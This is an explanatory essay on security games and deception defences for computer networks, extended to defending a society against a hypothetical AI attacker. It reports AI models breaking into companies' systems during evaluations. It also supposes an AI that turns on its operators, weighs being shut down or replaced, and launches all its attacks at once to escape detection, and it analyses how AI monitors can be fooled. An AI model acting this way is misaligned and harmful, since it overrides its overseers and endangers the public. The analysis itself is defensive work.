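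Their example has three machines worth 10, 0 and 6 to the attacker, and two possible appearances. The first suits the machines worth 10 and 0, and the second suits those worth 0 and 6. The defender therefore only has to decide how the worthless machine should look:

- If it looks like the machine worth 10, an attack on that pair is worth 5 on average, so the attacker chooses the machine worth 6.
- If it looks like the machine worth 6, the most valuable machine is the only one with its appearance, and the attacker gets 10.

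The first option is better and limits the attacker's expected gain to 6. If all three machines could look the same, the attacker would expect to gain 5.33, their average value. The paper proves that no disguise can reduce the attacker's expected gain below that average.

Administrators rarely change their networks, so the researchers assume that the defender picks one fixed set of disguises instead of randomizing as in the patrol games. They also consider an attacker who knows nothing about the disguises and has fixed preferences about how machines appear. A defender who knows those preferences can exploit them, but the resulting disguises generally do much worse if the attacker knows the scheme. PROTECT's designers faced a similar choice when they tuned Boston's patrols to an error-prone attacker. The tests used randomly generated networks of up to 20 machines, and the paper reports no deployment.

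Defenders can also add fake machines, called decoys or honeypots, that waste an attacker's time and raise an alert when touched. *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Allocation in Computer Networks* (Pibil, Lisy and colleagues, 2012) models how to use them to deceive and delay attackers. The evidence for decoys themselves is much better than the evidence for any game-theoretic way of placing them.

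*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) summarizes experiments with professional red teamers, whom companies hire to test their defences. In the largest, the Tularosa Study, more than 130 red teamers each attacked a test network with 50 real machines. Some also faced 50 decoys, and the researchers told some participants that the network might contain deception.

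Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before breaking into a real machine. Decoys made up half the network and attracted 52% of the commands aimed at particular machines, so participants apparently neither recognised them nor found them more tempting than real machines. Alerts on real machines fell by 44% per person, close to the 50% expected from doubling the number of machines. Ferguson-Walter acknowledges that the extra machines made the task longer and harder, but argues that this is part of how decoys work.

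Warning attackers about possible deception made the decoys more effective. Participants who were warned attacked twice as many decoys on average as those who were not, and misidentified 45% more machines. In an earlier case study, researchers told a three-person team that a network contained decoys when it had none, and the team confidently labelled some real machines as fake. These results fit the idea behind commitment, that a defender can benefit when the attacker knows the defender's policy.

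Few organizations try to use this advantage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran trials of decoys and similar tools with 121 organizations and 14 suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that 90% of organizations preferred not to advertise that they used such tools. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* describes the results so far as positive but reports a warning that decoys can create a false sense of security.

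The Tularosa participants had only two days, and no defenders responded to the alerts they set off. An attacker with more time and information might do better. When the three-person team received the decoy system's user guide, it avoided detection but had to work more slowly. The experiments also did not compare different ways of placing decoys, so they can't show whether a game-theoretic placement beats a simple one.

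### Which traffic to inspect

Security software can also inspect the data packets that travel across a network, but this slows the network down, so it can inspect only some of them. *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks* (Vaněk, Yin and colleagues, 2012) treats the acceptable delay as the defender's resource. The defender chooses what fraction of traffic to inspect at each checkpoint, such as a firewall, and the total traffic inspected must stay within a budget. The attacker controls several computers and chooses a target for each, or leaves it idle.

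In one published example, the route to a target worth 6 passes a checkpoint with a traffic flow of 3, and the route to a target worth 2 passes one with a flow of 5. The defender has a budget of 6, and the attacker loses 1 for each computer that the defender detects. In the solution, the defender inspects 85.7% of the traffic at the first checkpoint and 68.6% at the second. The attacker then strikes only the more valuable target, and the defender's expected loss is 0.86.

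The published solution falls just short of the 6/7 (about 85.71%) inspection rate needed to deter attacks on the more valuable target. The defender can do better by inspecting 86% and 68% of the traffic, which uses 5.98 of the budget and cuts the expected loss to zero by making every attack unprofitable. The researchers' solver sometimes found only a locally best answer, which may explain the difference.

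A plan this close to the threshold depends heavily on the estimated penalty for detection. If the attacker's true penalty were 0.5 instead of 1, the attacker would strike both targets and the defender's expected loss would be 1.48.

For larger networks, Vaněk and his co-authors ignore the penalty and use a faster approximate method. It took about 50 hours to solve a network with 2,000 nodes, 200 attacking computers and 20 targets. On much smaller networks, where they could compare it with the full model, its average error was less than 10% at a suitable level of detail. All the tests used simulated networks and assumed that inspection always recognises a malicious packet, and the paper reports no deployment.

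### What changes when software is the guard

A Coast Guard boat at one pier leaves another pier unguarded, but engineers can send a tested software fix to every machine that needs it, and an organization can run an automated monitor on all its machines at once. Protecting one target with these defences does not leave another exposed, so there is little need for a random schedule. Scheduling still matters for resources that cannot be copied, such as analysts' attention, engineers' time and the delay that users will tolerate.

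Suppose that, in the alert example, a monitor could investigate alerts by itself. If it read all 1,000 alerts but caught only half of the attacks, the attacker's best expected gain would be 5. This is lower than the 5.63 that analysts could limit the attacker to with 100 perfect inspections.

This calculation assumes that the monitor misses attacks at random. In practice, identical copies of the monitor will probably miss the same attacks. An attacker who finds an attack that they all miss gains 10 from a critical server. The defender can limit the damage by having the analysts continue their weighted random inspections and include alerts that the monitor has dismissed. This brings the gain for an attacker who can always fool the monitor back down to 5.63.

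Attackers also benefit from copying, because a flaw in widely used software exposes every machine that runs it until that machine is fixed. Defenders have little time to apply fixes. The Deep View, a newsletter, cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers had targeted 88% of known flaws within two days, though the figure presumably covers only flaws that attackers used. Deciding which machines to fix first may therefore matter more than choosing a long-run inspection rate.

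A bomber at an airport usually gets one attempt, but a network attacker can often try again and may lose almost nothing by failing. If a defence stops each attempt with 90% probability and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. High coverage therefore mainly delays a successful attack, unless the defender responds to detected attempts by cutting off the attacker's access or closing the gap.

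Attackers who are rarely caught are also hard to deter, because a penalty close to zero pushes the deterrence threshold towards 100%. A company can set penalties for its own staff, but not for an unidentified hacker abroad. Sinha and colleagues describe "audit games", in which an organization such as a hospital inspects a sample of the times its employees looked at private records and chooses how severely to punish violations. Harsher punishment deters more people but creates a hostile workplace, so the model lowers the organization's payoff as punishment becomes harsher.

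The models also require a list of the attacker's possible actions. Airport police can draw one up by walking through their terminals, but a network's defenders cannot list flaws that nobody has found yet. The choice of model is also uncertain. Sinha, Nguyen and their co-authors say that researchers choose games for computer security mainly by intuition, with little data to check whether the choice is right.

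### AI agents on both sides

AI makes repeated attempts even easier, because software can do work that once needed skilled people. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*, Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude, its AI model, to do about 90% of the work in a campaign. That figure doesn't measure how often the attacks succeeded.

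In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. Capacity's *How Anthropic AI was able to hack three companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this by reviewing its past security evaluations. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI called that attack a "significant security incident", according to Fortune (2026).

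The three companies had not detected the intrusions, according to The Deep View. In the models, coverage means the chance of catching an attack. These three cases are not enough to estimate that chance, because they were found in a search for break-ins. Anthropic would also have to count the attempts that failed and those that companies noticed.

In another case, the security startup Cathedral reported in October 2026 that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026).

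Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained access, but said it was limited to information about IT systems, sales and human resources. The intruders did not reach users' conversations with Claude, source code or the weights of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the same weaknesses, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security.

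Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic's monitoring worked in part, but not soon enough to keep the agents away from salaries and messages. A model that counts every detected attack as stopped would miss the difference between detecting an attack and stopping it in time. The case also shows that a network can include targets the defender only partly controls, since the agents got in through other companies' software. It does not show how much AI contributed, because Cathedral did not give a human team the same task.

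*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, introduces joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre on using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats. It explains what defenders could do, but does not measure how much safer this would make a network.

Security-game researchers would also need to check whether their models of attackers fit AI agents. The models fitted to the pirate and poaching games describe human mistakes, and an AI agent may make different mistakes or fewer. Researchers could repeat these games at little cost with language models as the attackers. The results would show whether quantal response describes such attackers and, if so, with what value of the rationality parameter λ. Until then, a defender has no good reason to apply a value chosen for human terrorists, such as Boston's 1.5, to an AI agent.

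The same doubt applies to decoys, because Ferguson-Walter attributes their success to human limitations. But part of their effect depends only on the number of machines, so that part should also work against AI. On a network of 50 real machines and 50 decoys, an attacker who cannot tell them apart and tries five at random has only about a 3% chance of avoiding every decoy. Trying more machines makes detection even more likely, so an AI agent's speed can become a disadvantage if the defender responds to the alerts quickly enough.

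## Defending a whole society against an AI attacker

Suppose a capable AI system turned against the people who run it and could attack any of a society's hospitals, power grids, ports and computer networks. The police at Los Angeles airport, by contrast, had about eight terminals to protect and could name the kinds of attacker they feared. Researchers did not design the deployed games for an AI attacker, and nobody has data on one, so applying them here is extrapolation. The theorems hold for any conflict that fits their assumptions, but a conflict with an AI could violate several of those assumptions.

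### What a cleverer attacker does not change

An AI could probably work out a defender's patrol probabilities better than any terrorist, using camera footage, budgets and stolen rosters. That alone does no harm, because a defender who commits to a mixed strategy already assumes that the attacker knows it. Only the schedule drawn for each day has to stay secret, and that is much easier to hide than how a whole country protects its ports.

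The zero-sum guarantee also holds no matter how intelligent the attacker is, as long as they can't predict or tamper with the random draw. The computer that makes the draw therefore needs protection too.

A zero-sum schedule limits the defender's expected loss whatever the AI wants. This is useful because an AI with unintended goals might go after money, computing power or the people who can switch it off, and its payoffs would be harder to guess than a terrorist's. The schedule also doesn't depend on a fitted model of the attacker, which an AI could corrupt by deception.

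But a limit on the expected loss is only useful if society can tolerate a loss that large, which depends on how many guards there are.

### A thousand equal targets

Suppose there are 1,000 targets, each worth 10 to the attacker when unguarded. To deter every attack, the defender's coverage must reach the deterrence threshold at all of them.

| What capture costs the attacker | Coverage needed | Guards needed |
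|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 100 |
| 10 | 50% | 500 |
| 1 | 90.9% | about 909 |
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 |

Having slightly too few guards removes the deterrence completely. If the attacker loses 10 when caught and there are 499 guards instead of 500, an attack gains the attacker 0.02 on average, so the attacker strikes. A defender who loses 10 from a successful attack then expects to lose about 5 instead of nothing. Concentrating the guards on some targets doesn't help, because the attacker will choose one of the others.

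A terrorist who is caught loses life or freedom, but an AI that runs as thousands of copies might lose only one copy or a rented server, which would put it near the bottom of the table. If one failed attack instead led people to find and switch off the whole system, the AI would lose everything it hoped to achieve, and 100 guards might be enough. Tracing attacks and shutting down the attacker could therefore replace hundreds of guards.

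Deterrence works less well if the AI also expects to lose by doing nothing, for example because its developers plan to replace it. If the AI loses 5 by staying quiet and 10 by being caught, the threshold for deterring it rises from 50% to 75%, which requires 750 guards. If it loses as much by staying quiet as by being caught, fewer than 1,000 guards will not deter it.

### Ten attempts, or fifty

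An attacker who loses little by failing can keep trying. If each attempt has a 90% chance of meeting a guard and the attempts are independent, 10 attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and 50 attempts have a 99.5% chance. To keep the chance of any success in 50 attempts below 5%, the defender needs coverage c such that

c⁵⁰ ≥ 0.95,

which means about 99.9%. That is 999 guards for 1,000 targets. At that point a random schedule has little left to do, since all it decides is which single target goes without a guard.

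Requiring that no attack succeed is too strict for most targets. If an attacker makes 50 attempts against 90% coverage, about five succeed. A society can absorb five successful attacks on ordinary office networks, where total damage matters more than whether any attack succeeds. The requirement makes sense only where a single success would be a catastrophe, as it might be at a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens. A defender could reserve near-complete coverage for a short list of such places.

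The defender can also limit the number of attempts. If the AI attacks one target at a time and is shut down the first time it is caught, 90% coverage leaves it only a 10% chance of any success, because its first attempt has to work. Keeping the chance that low against 50 attempts without a shutdown would take about 998 guards instead of 900. An AI that foresaw the shutdown would have good reason to launch all its attacks at once.

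### Several strikes at once

The deployed systems assume that the attacker strikes one target. In a zero-sum game where the losses add up, the guarantee still holds if the model includes the right number of strikes, but the expected loss rises and the best schedule changes. The table shows this for the earlier example with one patrol and three targets worth 10, 6 and 2.

| Simultaneous strikes | Best coverage of the three targets | Expected loss | Expected loss under the one-strike schedule |
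|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 6.80 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 8.00 | 9.50 |

Against an attacker who strikes every target, the best schedule keeps the patrol at the most valuable one rather than randomizing. But if the patrol prepares for three strikes and only one comes, the attacker can hit the second target and gain 6 instead of 3.75.

The defender needs to know how many strikes to expect, which would be especially hard with an AI that can copy itself. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (De Nittis and Gatti, 2018) studies what happens when the defender gets this number wrong. In its model, one patrol moves between targets that have alarms, and the attacker can see where the patrol is. The attacker can strike several places at once or use one strike to draw the patrol away from another target. The paper's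 motivating example is the series of attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015, three of which were within about 1,150 metres of each other.

De Nittis and Gatti prove that if the defender overestimates or underestimates the attacker's resources by just one, its loss can be arbitrarily many times what it would have been with a correct estimate. That ratio can be huge even when both losses are small, so it can make the error look more serious than it is. They prefer to measure the difference between the two losses, which grows with the size of the error.

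Outside zero-sum games, the defender also has to know whether the attacker is watching, unless the attacker can strike only once and the guards can cover any one target. In that case, the Stackelberg schedule is safe either way. Korzhyk and colleagues show how it stops being safe either way in a game with one guard, two strikes and three targets, one of them especially sensitive.

| Target | Attacker's gain if unguarded | Attacker's gain if guarded | Defender's loss if unguarded | Defender's loss if guarded |
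|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive target | 3 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Each of the other two | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A guard at the sensitive target prevents little damage but makes the target less attractive to an attacker who is watching. Against such an attacker, the defender does best by guarding the sensitive target two-thirds of the time and each of the other two one-sixth of the time. Each target is then worth 1.67 to the attacker, and the defender expects to lose 5 if the attacker strikes the two lesser targets. If the attacker isn't watching, the guard can't influence which targets are chosen and does more good at the two lesser ones. The attacker then hits the sensitive target and one of the others, and the defender expects to lose 12.5.

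Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, found a fast way to compute the defender's schedule when the attacker isn't watching. They also proved that computing the best schedule is NP-hard when the attacker is watching. An AI attacker probably would be, so a society defending against one would face the harder problem, though fast approximations might be good enough in practice, as they were for the air marshals.

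### What a glimpse gives away

An AI that can't steal today's roster might still see part of it, for instance through a hacked camera at one port. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows how much this can matter in a zero-sum game with two guards and four targets. At targets 1 and 2, the defender gains 1 point for stopping an attack and loses 2 for failing to stop one. At targets 3 and 4, it gains 2 or loses 1. The defender does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, which gives it an average score of zero. Many schedules produce these probabilities, and they are equally good until the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard.

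| Schedule | Defender's average if nothing leaks | Defender's average if target 1 is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 and 2 on two-thirds of days, 3 and 4 on the rest | 0 | −1.33 |
| Use all six possible pairs | 0 | −0.89 |
| Always guard 1, with 2 on 5/9 of days, and 3 or 4 on 2/9 each | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Under the first schedule, an attacker who sees whether target 1 is guarded can work out the whole roster. The third schedule always guards target 1, so the attacker learns nothing by looking at it. This schedule is the best possible response to this leak, but the defender has to know where the leak is, and finding such a schedule is NP-hard in general.

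*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) proves that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable, because when the number of guards is fixed, a guard seen in one place must be missing from another. In one example, two rangers patrol four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, following one of three rosters chosen at random. A poacher who checks a single area in the morning can always identify one that will be unguarded in the afternoon.

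Standard algorithms make this worse because they save computing time by using few rosters. Xu and colleagues propose keeping the same coverages but spreading the probability over as many rosters as possible. In simulated air marshal games with 100 flights, their method produced 99,997 different rosters in 100,000 draws, while the column generation method used in ASPEN used an average of 53. In a simulated patrol game with nine areas, the attacker gained little even from seeing six of them at the start. The researchers were testing the method for the air marshals' software at the time.

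An attacker who sees one guard unavoidably learns something about the other targets, but with 1,000 targets this can be very little. If the defender places 500 guards completely at random, seeing one lowers the chance that any other target is guarded from 50% to 49.95%. If the defender instead alternates at random between two fixed rosters, one glimpse reveals which of the 1,000 targets are guarded.

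The more serious danger is an attacker who can see whether a target is guarded before striking. At 90% coverage, an AI that can look at ten targets has a 65% chance of finding at least one without a guard, and with 50 targets the chance is 99.5%. Ten or 50 attempted attacks would have the same odds, but looking may carry no risk of capture. Visible guards then protect an unguarded target only if they can reach it before the attack is over. Hidden checks, such as an analyst's choice of which alerts to read, should hold up better against this surveillance.

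### Ties and small sacrifices

The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between targets chooses the one that is best for the defender. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, point out that such ties are the normal result in security games. As long as the attacker has a single favourite target, the defender can usually do better by moving protection there from other targets until a second one becomes equally attractive.

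The usual answer is to change the schedule slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers the target the defender wants it to choose, but this works only if the attacker never accepts a small loss. In the Coast Guard paper's table, when the leader plays *a* 66% of the time instead of two-thirds, a follower can lower the leader's payoff by 2 points by giving up only 0.02 of its own. An AI that wanted to do harm would make this trade, and one that slightly misjudged its options might make it by accident.

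Bulinski and colleagues show that when the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a wide range and the best commitment requires mixing, the damage from a harmful alternative reply is rarely negligible. Security games have more structure than random tables of payoffs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but their frequent ties suggest the same conclusion. Bulinski and colleagues recommend schedules that account for nearly optimal replies, though they warn that existing methods don't scale to large games.

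They also cite a 2018 paper by Guo, Gan and others about games in which the patrols' constraints rule out even the small change. Suppose that one patrol always covers both a clinic and the electricity substation next door, and the attacker values them equally. The defender loses 1 if the clinic is hit and 10 if the substation is. Both places get the same coverage under any schedule, so the defender can't make the attacker prefer the clinic. Calculating the equilibrium still involves assuming an attack on the clinic, which gives a loss of 1 when the defender could lose 10.

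The zero-sum schedule avoids these problems because targets that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. When nobody knows an AI attacker's aims, this is a good reason to choose the zero-sum schedule over one based on estimates of those aims.

### Agencies that do not coordinate

No single agency assigns all of a society's guards. Hospitals, power companies, ports and police forces each protect their own sites, and sometimes more than one protects the same site. Two agencies with 500 guards each could cover 1,000 targets if they coordinated. If each draws its own random schedule independently, a given target has no guard on a quarter of days, so coverage falls to 75%. With ten agencies of 100 guards each, it falls to 65%.

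Lack of coordination does even more damage when losses don't simply add up. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, argue that standard models leave out dependencies between targets. Suppose a power grid can survive the loss of one of its three substations but not two, and the attacker strikes all three at once. If three companies each guard their own substation on two days out of three, chosen independently, at least two are unguarded on 26% of days. A shared roster with the same number of guards leaves exactly one unguarded every day, so the attack never causes a blackout. Each substation has the same coverage in both cases, so coverage alone no longer describes how safe the grid is.

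Agencies may also want different things. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge study defenders who value the targets differently and each plan for their own benefit. A stable set of schedules, in which no defender would gain by changing its own, may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. However, an almost stable set always exists if every defender would rather see any attack fail. This guarantee no longer holds if one defender wants some attack to succeed. That could happen if a society relied on AI systems for its defence and one of them shared the attacker's aims.

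Defenders find it harder to agree when each patrol covers several targets at once. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (Song, Ling and Fang, 2023) describes two agencies protecting four sites arranged in a square. One agency patrols the rows and the other patrols the columns. In this model, guards can influence where the attack happens but can't stop it. The first agency would rather have the attack fall on one diagonal of the square, and the second prefers the other diagonal. Whichever site is due to be attacked, one agency can shift its patrols to move the attack to a site it would rather lose, so no arrangement of patrols is stable.

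Song and colleagues prove that if patrols may leave some sites on their route unguarded, two agencies can always reach a stable arrangement, and a computer can find it quickly. That freedom may suit the agencies better than the public, because each can invite attacks on the places it cares least about. A society facing an AI attacker would do better to have one body draw up the roster, or at least to have the agencies share their rosters every morning. But a shared roster is also more valuable to anyone who steals it.

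### Attack paths that nobody listed

Every calculation so far assumes that the defender has a complete list of targets and ways to attack them. Real attackers have used paths that no defender could have listed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the example of Stuxnet, an American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. The attack used four Windows flaws that Microsoft and Windows users did not know about. A capable AI might find a more basic flaw, such as a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet.

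If defenders designed a security game before anyone discovered the flaw in the cryptography, they would assume the cryptography was sound and assign guards to servers and buildings. No choice of probabilities for those assignments could make up for the missing attack path. Defenders can use game theory to weigh the attack paths they know about, but they need research to find new ones.

An attack method that guards wouldn't recognize limits how much they can reduce the risk. Suppose that 99.9% coverage keeps the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds just under 5%, but there is also a 5% chance that the AI knows a method no guard would recognize. The total risk is then about 9.6%, and even a guard at every target can't bring it below 5%. Beyond a certain point, looking for unknown weaknesses is a better use of money than adding guards.

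Defenders who found such a weakness first could replace the affected cryptography before anyone exploited it. But some organizations would take longer than others to switch, and an attacker who found the weakness in the meantime could use it against those that had not yet done so.

### When both sides get stronger

AI will help both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that which side benefits more depends on how far both have improved. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, more investment by both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender.

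Their software model is simple enough to work through. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender independently finds and fixes D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, and the expected number of these is

A × (N − D)/N.

With 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
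|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 999 | about 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. When each side has found 900 of the 1,000 flaws, the attacker still has as many usable ones as when each had found 100. The attacker runs out of usable flaws only when the defender has found almost all 1,000. The defender in the 50-attempt example likewise needed almost complete coverage to be safe.

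Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point must hold. The defender must eventually be able to defend every point fully. Until then, there must be gaps the attacker can exploit. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point. The second condition is the most doubtful for a society facing an AI, because people keep building new systems and writing new code, while the model assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe say the defender wins in the long run if tools can find most flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

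They expect missile defence to be an exception. If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each has a 90% chance of hitting it, 1% of the missiles get through. One missile in an attack of 100 gets through, but ten get through in an attack of 1,000, even though the defender also has ten times as many interceptors. The attacker keeps gaining because the defender has to stop each missile separately and can't form a complete barrier.

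This distinction suggests which defences to build against an AI, although Garfinkel and Dafoe do not discuss such an attacker. Guards and monitors that judge each attempt separately are like interceptors. If their error rate stays constant, more attacks get through as attempts increase. Fixing a flaw is more like closing a gap in a wall, because it stops every later attempt to use that flaw.

### Cheap coverage or cheap attacks

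In the optimistic case, AI could make near-complete coverage affordable. Hiring 999 guards is expensive, but running another copy of an AI monitor costs little. Imperfect monitors can also be enough. If an attack has to get past three independent checks that each catch 90% of attacks, only one in 1,000 gets through, which is the 99.9% coverage needed in the 50-attempt example.

The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) supports part of this argument. It notes that attacks usually take several steps, and that each gives the defender a chance to detect the attacker. It also reports that in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and fixed 61% of them. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so defenders could probably do better today.

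Defenders may also benefit if both sides use similar tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender gains when the two sides tend to find the same flaws, because the defender can fix the flaws that both know about. A developer can also search new code for flaws before releasing it, before any attacker has had a chance to look.

However, the three checks may not be independent, especially if they all use the same AI model. If a shared weakness lets one attack in 100 past all three, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds rises from 5% to about 42%.

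*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI could shift the balance towards attackers. Automated attacks might take minutes instead of weeks and be over before human defenders can respond, and many organizations struggle with even basic security. The speed argument is weaker where the defence is automated too, but slow adoption of defensive tools is a real problem.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at the organizations that are furthest behind and notes that there are already more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If so, many poorly protected organizations are safe today mainly because nobody has got round to attacking them. An AI that could run thousands of attacks at once would remove that protection without finding any new flaws. The paper cites work by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones,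 but also to help them design products with fewer weaknesses.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that software for finding flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and that it is hard to predict which way the balance will shift. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI might increase it. Biology is a worrying case for the optimistic argument because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than fixing a program.

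None of this work measures the balance for a whole society. The optimistic case seems stronger for large technology companies, which can adopt new defences quickly, than for a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff. That difference matters a lot when an attacker can choose among all of them. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 targets have 99.9% coverage and the other ten have 50%. Average coverage is above 99%, but an AI that attacks only those ten has a 99.9% chance of at least one success. If all the targets are equally valuable, the solution to a security game would be to assign any spare engineers and analysts to the weakest ten first.
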